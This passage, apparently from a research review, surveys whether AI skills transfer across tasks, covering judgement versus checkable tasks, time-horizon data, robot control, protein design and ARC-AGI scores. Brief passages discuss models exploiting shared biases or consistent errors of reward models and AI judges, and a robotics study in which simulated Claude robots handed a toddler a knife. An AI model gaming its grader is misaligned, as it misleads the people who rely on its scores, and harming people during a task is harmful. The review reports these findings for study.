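Training on checkable tasks can undo some of what a model learned from open-ended training. When the researchers trained the chat-trained model further with maths RLVR, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, but its Arena-Hard score hardly changed.

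A bigger problem is that a reward model trained on people's preferences and a language model acting as judge may favour the same features in an answer, so training could raise the scores from both without making the answers more useful. Chat training still led maths RLVR on Arena-Hard, by 77.0% to 62.8%, after scores were adjusted for length and formatting. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the models in the same order but gave much lower scores, and the AlpacaEval lead shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. The study also tested only single replies, and recommending a hotel in one message is very different from deciding what a laboratory should work on next year.

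### One curve or two

In June 2026, Anthropic and the philosopher Toby Ord disagreed about whether frontier models' gains on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that need judgement. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Ord replied that models had improved more on checkable tasks, and that their performance on other tasks may follow a lower curve.

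A lower curve for judgement tasks could mean that models are a fixed time behind on them or that they are falling further behind. Suppose the checkable tasks that models can complete double in length every four months, and the judgement tasks they can complete are currently only an eighth as long. If the judgement tasks also double in length every four months, models will always be a year behind on them. If they double every eight months, the gap will grow from eightfold to 64-fold in two years. In the first case, Anthropic would be right about the rate of improvement and Ord about the level.

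Progress on tasks that need judgement could also level off. The commentator Thane Ruthenis argues that unbounded progress is possible only on tasks that are easy to verify. Favaro and Clark consider a similar possibility, that more computing power and data may not produce a great researcher's judgement, but they think a stall is unlikely.

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in its engineers' coding sessions by May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. A separate Claude model judged the sessions, counting a success only when the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Engineers' requests may also have changed over those months, and Anthropic notes that such changes can shift the rates in the short term.

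These tasks are open-ended in that the engineer doesn't know what the solution will look like, but many of them are still checkable. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The problem was vague, but anyone could see whether the crashes had stopped. So the rise to 76% is good evidence that models have become better at working out how to reach a goal, but much weaker evidence that they have become better at work whose results are hard to judge.

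In one experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

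Anthropic's test of choosing a next research step is closer to what Ord had in mind. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

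The absolute scores mean little because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because every model faced the same moments. But with 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

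Odds, meaning successes divided by failures, allow a rough comparison of the two trends. The odds of success on open-ended coding rose about ninefold in six months (from 26:74 to 76:24), while the odds of beating the researcher's next step rose about 1.7-fold in five months. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the numbers fit Ord's view better than they fit a single curve.

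Code quality is a better case for Anthropic. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026. No program can fully check whether code will be easy for another engineer to understand and build on, so this is progress on something that needs judgement. But the evidence is staff impressions, which not all staff share, and it can't show whether code quality improved as fast as anything else.

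Elsewhere in the article, Favaro and Clark are also more cautious than the sentence about a single curve suggests. They write that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals.

### Measurements since June

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Anthropic, horizons were doubling roughly every four months by mid-2026, and METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, close to the longest it could measure without new tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported results on a wider set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities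 were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

In one of METR's judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful.

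Models did improve on the design task, however. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". (Clearing the bar presumably didn't require being useful to METR.) This is some evidence that judgement is still improving, but these labels don't measure how fast. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

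METR had seen the same contrast within a single model. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

Data from inside AI companies also show lower performance on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

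OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of real tasks lasting two to four hours, although METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an Anthropic model months earlier. Performance on real work seems to lag behind performance on METR's tasks, but it was improving quickly. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had at least roughly doubled in seven months.

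It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data with time horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizons and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend, if extrapolated, would predict. That would support the more pessimistic version of Ord's view, though four months is a short period.

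Errors in METR's measurements are unlikely to explain a gap of this size. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, far less than the gap's factor of 33. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

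But checkability probably explains only part of the gap between benchmarks and real work. OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring training runs, with an estimated success rate of 79%, and far worse at writing the code that runs finished models for users, at 25%. Monitoring often calls for judgement about whether something looks wrong, whereas engineers can test whether code works and time how fast it runs. If checkability were all that mattered, the agents should have done better at writing the code. Real tasks may also be harder because they involve large, unfamiliar systems or instructions that leave out what a colleague would know. Some of the gap could therefore close without judgement improving.

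### Whether models can judge research

Yin and colleagues' experiment suggests that developers can use a reward model to train models on tasks without checkable answers. Even reward models with 3 billion or 4 billion parameters produced most of the gains in conversation. A developer could try to train research judgement the same way, with a model that scores research ideas, but this would work only if that model could tell good ideas from bad ones.

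Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people on another of METR's judgement tasks, which was to score philosophical arguments. A model that judges less accurately than people could still be useful, because random errors tend to average out over many verdicts. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because a model trained on the verdicts could learn to exploit those errors.

Hindsight may make judging easier. In Anthropic's test of models' suggestions for next research steps, the judge could use the outcome of each session as well as the suggestions. But those outcomes followed from the researcher's choices, so the judge had to guess where the model's suggestion would have led.

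Waiting for results would also be slow when a project takes months. If models cannot judge untested ideas well, developers who want to improve models' research judgement will have to pay experts to grade the work, or hope that training on checkable tasks improves that judgement enough.

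## Whether learning carries across modalities and into robots

Most of the transfer described so far is from one kind of text to another. Pictures, video and robot movements differ more from text, and robots are a practical test of whether learning can transfer between such different kinds of data. Text is plentiful, but recordings of robots at work are scarce because someone usually has to operate the robot, so developers want robots to learn from other robots, videos of people, or text.

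### One network for words, pictures and movements

A transformer works on lists of numbers called vectors, so it can take in anything engineers can convert into vectors. An early example was Gato, a network with 1.2 billion parameters. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained it to play video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

Gato's tokenizer split text into pieces and gave each piece a number from 0 to 31,999. It scaled each reading from a robot's joints to between −1 and 1 and sorted it into one of 1,024 bins, numbered from 32,000 upwards. A reading of 0, in the middle of the range, became roughly token 32,512. The network then looked up each token's vector in a table learned during training. Gato cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and used a small network to turn each square into a vector, so a 128-by-128 camera image became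 64 vectors.

Gato acted by predicting the next token, as a language model does, and software converted the token back into a word, a button press or a movement.

Sharing a network in this way doesn't show that the tasks help each other, because a large enough network can store its skills separately. To show transfer, researchers still have to compare the network with a copy trained without the other data.

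### What Gato's tasks did for each other

Gato learned 604 tasks, nearly all of them by imitating recordings of specialist programs, and it scored at least half as well as the specialist on more than 450. But this breadth made it worse at Atari. Gato matched or beat the average person on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design and size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Reed and colleagues thought a larger Gato might close the gap, but they had kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time.

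"A Generalist Agent" tested transfer by holding four tasks out of pretraining and then fine-tuning on a few demonstrations of each. It compared four versions of a smaller Gato with 364 million parameters: one pretrained on all the pretraining data, one only on tasks from the same family as the target, one only on images and text, and one not pretrained at all.

On two tasks that don't use images, balancing a pole and assembling parts with a simulated arm, pretraining on all the data worked best, so data from other families of task helped. But pretraining only on images and text gave no benefit for the pole and worsened performance on assembly. On the third task, collecting apples in a simulated 3D world, images and text helped, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural. On the fourth, Atari boxing, the network with no pretraining seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suggest this is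 because the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

Training Gato on one task sometimes helped it with another, mainly when the two had similar inputs. There was little sign that training a network on text about the world helps it move objects.

Two further experiments are more encouraging but harder to interpret. In simulation, larger versions of Gato needed fewer demonstrations to learn to stack unfamiliar shapes, although a larger network might also adapt faster for reasons unrelated to pretraining. On a real arm, Gato's training had only covered stacking red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. But Gato's earlier training already included stacking with the same arm, and Reed and colleagues also gave it simulated demonstrations of the new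 task.

*RoboCat* (2023) describes a successor that learned from several kinds of robot. It could adapt to a new task using 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, then practise it to produce more training data for itself.

### Learning from other robots and from people

The next step was to start from a model already trained on images and text. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) recounts how Google researchers took a language model that could read images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, took an instruction and a camera image as input and produced the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Roboticists call this kind of system a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

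In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot and retrained RT-2 on a mixture of them. Its researchers then tested one of Google's robots on skills that appeared only in recordings of a different arm. The original RT-2 succeeded in 27.3% of attempts and the retrained one in 75.8%. A version retrained without the other arm's recordings succeeded in 42.8%, so transfer between the robots had a large effect, adding 33 percentage points.

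The project also tested transfer from the web. A version with 5 billion parameters that started from random connection strengths almost never succeeded, while a web-pretrained version of the same size succeeded in 44.4% of attempts. In contrast, text and images from the web had done little for Gato's assembly task. This may be partly because the project's robots use camera images and follow written instructions, which makes web data much more relevant.

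Model size also mattered. When a lab already had plenty of recordings from its own robot, a 35-million-parameter network did worse after training on the pooled data than after training on the lab's data alone. The 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 did not do worse. As with the multilingual models in the second section, this is better evidence of breadth than of growing transfer.

In late 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested more directly whether transfer is growing. Its researchers recorded people doing household tasks, tracked their hands, and treated the person as another kind of robot. They then fine-tuned a VLA on robot data, with or without the human recordings, and tested the robot in situations that only the human recordings covered. For example, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human recordings showed eggs being sorted by colour.

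The researchers repeated the comparison with models whose pretraining ranged from very narrow to very broad. The human recordings gave little or no benefit after narrow pretraining, but nearly doubled performance after the broadest, which included many scenes, tasks and types of robot. The broadly pretrained models also represented human and robot movements more similarly, which would explain why the human recordings helped with robot tasks.

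This is some of the best evidence that transfer can grow, because every level of pretraining had its own control. But it covers only one company's models and a handful of tasks. A broader pretraining mixture is usually also larger, so breadth may not explain all of the growth.

Finished robot products provide much less evidence about transfer. *Google DeepMind unveils its first "thinking" robotics AI* reports the company's statement that Gemini Robotics 1.5 transferred skills from a two-armed robot's grippers to a humanoid's more intricate hands without special tuning. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) introduced a newer version as the company's most capable VLA. Google tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box, and success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, according to the Chinese news report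 *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026).

In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in order with 96% success, though Google did not disclose the number of attempts. The robot used two models, one to keep track of the job and one to move the arms and hands. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes the robot maker's chief executive as saying performance improved markedly after a few weeks of post-training and dropped only slightly on the real production line.

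The small drop is a sign of near transfer, from a practice setting to a factory. None of these figures comes from a comparison of a model that learned from other robots or tasks with one that didn't, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from transfer.

### Video models and untrained tasks

A network that generates video has to learn a good deal about how things look and move. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer et al., 2025) tested whether this knowledge is useful for other visual tasks. The researchers gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, such as to trace the edges of the objects or move a marker through a maze, and took the resulting video as its answer.

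Veo 3 solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. Veo 3 could also outline objects and detect edges, tasks that engineers had long built separate systems to do.

This is clearly an increase in breadth from one generation to the next. It may not be an increase in transfer, because the newer model may have seen more videos of mazes in training, and Google hasn't published what either model trained on. A language model also rewrites the user's instructions before they reach Veo, so the language model could have solved some of the puzzles. To check this, the researchers gave several of the tasks to a language model alone, and it couldn't reliably solve them from the picture.

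### Predicting the result of an action

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WOVEN*, ran a much better controlled experiment on visual transfer. They noticed that models which read both images and text tend to fail at several kinds of task involving change, such as judging how a camera has turned or what a robot should do next. They hypothesized that these tasks depend on one underlying skill.

They describe a change by three things: the scene before, s, an action, a, and the scene after, s′. A question hides one of them. Predicting the result means estimating

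P(s′ | s, a)

the probability of each possible later scene, given the earlier one and the action. Working out what someone did means estimating P(a | s, s′). Other questions ask what would have happened after a different action, or put shuffled frames in order.

Ordinary video shows only what happened, not what would have happened after a different action, so Fan and colleagues used a video generator to make several clips from the same starting picture, each with a different action. They turned these into about 36,000 multiple-choice questions, with wrong answers usually taken from the other clips. In effect, they used what the video generator had learned about how scenes change to teach a language model.

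They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, on about 23,000 of the questions. The table compares its accuracy (in percent) with that of people and of GPT-5.4, the best of the 38 existing models they tested. The last two columns cover questions where the researchers altered the starting picture but kept the action the same. Guessing would score 25%.

| | Ordinary questions | Objects rearranged | Appearance changed |
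| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 92.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8 | 62.7 | 95.5 |
| Small model before training | 26.4 | 22.6 | 19.7 |
| Small model after training | 89.3 | 35.0 | 41.6 |

After training, the small model easily beat GPT-5.4 on ordinary questions, and its score was almost as high (88.2%) on kinds of places it had never seen. But it did far worse than GPT-5.4 when the starting picture changed. It seems to have learned what each action usually does more than how to work out the result in a particular scene.

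Even so, training on the full set improved scores on 12 of 26 outside benchmarks. Fan and colleagues counted only gains of more than 2 percentage points as improvements. On SAT, a test of spatial reasoning, the score rose from 37.3% to 61.3%. Reinforcement learning again transferred better than imitation. It improved scores on 11 of those 12 benchmarks, while imitation alone did so on 7.

The researchers also split the training set into 11 subsets of about 2,000 questions, each with one type of action and one family of question. Each of the 22 benchmarks that involve visual change improved with at least one subset, by up to 27.3 points, but no single subset improved all 22. Getting gains on all 22 required picking the best subset separately for each benchmark after seeing the results, and with that many tries, luck alone could lift some scores by 2 points.

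Luck is unlikely to explain most of the 27-point gain. The other four benchmarks, which test skills like recognising what is in a picture, got the same treatment and never gained more than 1.4 points. Fan and colleagues also ran a fairer test, choosing a mixture of questions in advance and then trying it on new benchmarks. On questions about people's and robots' actions, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 37.9%, averaged over eight training runs. An unselected mixture of the same size reached 36.4%. A gain of 5 to 7 points is probably a better guide to what a developer could expect than 27.

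In another experiment, the researchers kept the training set for each of three benchmarks at 2,000 questions and replaced some of the benchmark's own questions with WOVEN questions. They could replace 30–50% without much loss of accuracy. On SAT, training only on WOVEN questions gave the highest accuracy, which means a transfer ratio above 1. This is very rare, and it may reflect the quality of SAT's training questions as much as transfer.

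Two subsets tended to help the same benchmarks when they contained the same kind of question about different actions, but not when they showed the same action with different kinds of question. Surface similarity was therefore a poor guide to transfer, as it was for the negotiation games in the first section.

Models learned to place a frame correctly between its neighbours only when they were trained on the order of events. Training on passive physical events, such as objects falling, lowered accuracy by 10.2 points on a benchmark about the results of people's actions. Understanding visual change therefore seems to be a few related skills rather than one. Fan and colleagues report that the gains also occur in larger models, but their detailed comparisons use the small model, so it is unclear whether transfer grows with size.

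### General-purpose language models controlling robots

Until 2026, a language model typically planned a robot's task and left the movements to other software or to a vision-language-action (VLA) model. That changed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Williams, it chose the gripper's exact positions itself and briefly led specialist models on the robot benchmark RoboDojo.

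Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested newer models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

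Nearly half of Astra's successes came from three tasks that it completed every time: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

How well a model controls a robot depends heavily on the software between them. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control the joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that already handles movement. It concluded that frontier models could not control a humanoid without such a controller. If that is still true of the newest models, their perfect record at walking is probably due in large part to one. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports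 a similar result for Astra, which did worse when it set joint angles than when it chose where the gripper should go and let other software calculate the angles.

Specialist models are still better at carrying out movements. In *VICTR* (2026), a pilot study on a two-armed robot, Astra wrote its own program to connect to the robot, then planned one to three seconds of movement at a time. The researchers judged it a capable planner but found specialist models better at physical execution. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a simulated test in which four leading language models all lost to a specialist at tasks like opening doors and pouring. But language models did much better than specialists at following instructions and understanding space. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the instructions mentioned the handles.

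In these results, the transfer from text and code to physical movement may be less far than it looks, because a language model controls a robot largely by writing code, which it has been trained on extensively. The developers may also have trained the models on robot tasks directly.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tried to separate these explanations. Across 21 language models, those with higher coding scores usually controlled robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This fits the idea that coding skill carries over, but it would also happen if developers were improving everything at once. The newest leaders beat the robot ratings predicted from their coding scores by wide margins, 382 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 190 for Claude Fable 5.2. On Playground's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival, so these margins multiply the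 odds by roughly nine and three. The margins hardly changed when general intelligence scores were also taken into account.

Playground believes the developers have fine-tuned these models for robots but can't confirm it. The explanation is plausible, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released at about the same time, stayed close to the trend. If Playground is right, the recent jump comes mostly from direct training, and the older trend is the better estimate of how much comes from coding. The jump could also come from better spatial reasoning, which coding tests hardly measure. Williams notes that OpenAI had promoted the first Astra for its skill at 3D modelling.

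The models' good conduct doesn't carry over to robots as well as their skill does. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first described in text and then with a simulated robot to control. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates aren't typical. They attribute much of the problem to models misunderstanding what is around them. A model that knows toddlers shouldn't have knives can still bring them one if it doesn't recognise the toddler or the knife.

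### Designing proteins

Specialist networks have also dominated protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and much of drug design involves finding a protein that sticks to a chosen target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design such proteins by reasoning and writing code.

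*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 used the 3D structures of five target proteins to design the shapes of small proteins intended to bind to them. Specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. RFdiffusion, a specialist model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, but the two models weren't tested side by side.

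*OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, breaks the 35 successes down by target. One target had 18 of them, and another had only one. The rate for an unfamiliar target could therefore be much higher or lower than 10.9%.

In a second round, the designers started from existing antibodies and changed their sequences. Of 182 new versions of the target-binding parts, 70% bound to the target. This task is easier because the overall structure already works.

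Newer models did better on computer tests. The score for ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability rose from 0.41 for GPT-5.6 to 0.57 for GPT-6.2. On MotifBench, which tests whether a model can design a protein around a given fragment, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion, but an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

The designs show that a general-purpose model can do part of a specialist's job, and the scores suggest that each generation does it better. Both are weaker evidence of transfer from unrelated subjects, because biology papers and protein databases contain plenty of text that a language model can learn from. OpenAI also acknowledges that memorised data may have affected some of the benchmarks. The models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which specialist networks do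 very well. Researchers would need a version of GPT-6 trained without biology data to tell how much of its ability came from other subjects.

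## How models do on tasks designed to be unfamiliar

GPT-6's protein designs are hard to interpret because its training data probably included a lot of biology. One way to avoid this problem is to test models on tasks unlike anything in their training data. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, which grew out of the AI researcher François Chollet's argument about why high scores can mislead.

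### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. He bases this definition on the argument that developers can make a program skilled at any fixed task by writing knowledge of the task into it or giving it more training data. With enough of either, a program can become excellent at chess without getting any better at learning other games.

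In a much simplified form, his measure of efficiency is the average of

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

over many tasks, counting only those on which the system reaches a set level of skill. The top of the fraction is how far the task goes beyond the situations the system practised on. The bottom is the relevant knowledge it started with plus the practice it needed.

Suppose two people become equally good at a new card game, one after 5 hands and the other after 500. The first learned far more efficiently, but if that person grew up playing a nearly identical game, we can't conclude much about who is the better learner.

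This is a serious problem for testing language models, whose training data includes much of the internet. Chollet's solution was to write tasks that need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide, or that one shape can be inside another. Having read more should then give a test-taker little advantage.

### Grid puzzles

Each puzzle in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Suppose the first pair shows three blue shapes and then only the largest of them, now red, and the next pair shows the same change with five green shapes. Given four yellow shapes, most people would draw only the largest one, in red. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to earlier puzzles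 shouldn't help.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. According to its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did much worse. They took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, Chollet wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2024).

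In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on new ARC puzzles, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, so the format was familiar.

The foundation attributes the jump to reasoning at test time. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 when they answered without such reasoning. If so, years of larger models and more pretraining data greatly increased the number of tasks models could do but did little to help them with this kind of unfamiliar task.

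ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complicated. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

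For example, a player might press a key and see a small square move, then find that it stops at grey cells and changes colour when it crosses a striped one. After a few more moves, the player might guess that the aim is to get the square to a frame of the same colour. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

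The foundation's designers avoided letters, numbers, real-world pictures and resemblances to existing video games. They also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too alike if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

An AI system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people. Thinking, using tools and writing notes don't count as actions, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains. The Decoder gives the formula for a single level as

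score = (human actions / AI actions)²

Suppose the typical person needs 10 actions to complete a level. A system that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A system that needs 5 would score 400%, but the score for each level is now capped at 115%. The level scores are then combined into a score for each game, and the game scores into an overall score.

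Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error. A system that completed every level but took about 3.6 times as many actions as a person would score 7.8%, so the score isn't the percentage of levels solved.

The human figures come from 458 members of the public, who each had one attempt at each game they played. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes two changes to the scoring. Each level is now scored against the median player instead of the second-best, and the cap rose from 100% to 115% so that one poor level no longer keeps an otherwise excellent player below 100%. Together, these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

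At least two people solved each game, which is what the foundation means when it says, as it often does, that people can solve 100% of them. In the data for the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimated from the same logs that the average tester would score 48%. A system that scores 100% is therefore doing much better than a typical person.

### From below 1% to 100%

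When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, and the other leading models that The Decoder lists scored lower. Claude Opus 4.8 later set a record with 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. On 9 July, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, the best result at the time. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% two weeks later.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it on the Semi-Private set, which consists of unpublished games that the foundation uses to test companies' models. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $18,817.

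The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarises conversations when they no longer fit in the context window.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for newer models with both harnesses. The table below combines them with the foundation's own figures. The 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol with an adapter is an estimate that a forum commenter, intenex, quotes from a published scorecard.

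| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | about 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and seems to mix scores from different harnesses. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is presumably an adapter score, since Faisal gives 81.2% for the standard harness.

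The most widely repeated comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that those scores come from different harnesses. The improvement is still large when the harness is the same. In about eight weeks, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from roughly 30% to 99.9% with the adapter.

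Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was also fast. The foundation runs a yearly competition in which entries have no internet access and little computing power. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives a limit of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The best entry in 2025 scored 24% on the private test set at 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the results released on 4 December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same figure. Three other teams passed the 85% target set in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

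The competition result is easier to trust than commercial models' scores. Entries run offline, so no company could have collected the private puzzles while its model solved them. The winning code is also public, whereas OpenAI has published little about how it trained Astra.

### Two settings that tripled a score

The dispute about harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tried to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple-looking games even though it had already finished *Pokémon FireRed* and solved open problems in mathematics.

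OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model eventually couldn't see its early moves either.

OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning between moves and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and during training.

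According to OpenAI, the foundation chose a plain harness to make comparisons fair and weaknesses easy to see. Every model gets the same minimal interface, so nobody can win by writing better software around an ordinary model. But the same interface can suit one model better than another. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness but slightly lower with an adapter.

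ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort support OpenAI's diagnosis. With the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it was 98.4% at medium effort and 98.6% at maximum, and Constantin reports that it was still 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. Extra reasoning seems to have mainly helped the model reconstruct what it had worked out and then lost.

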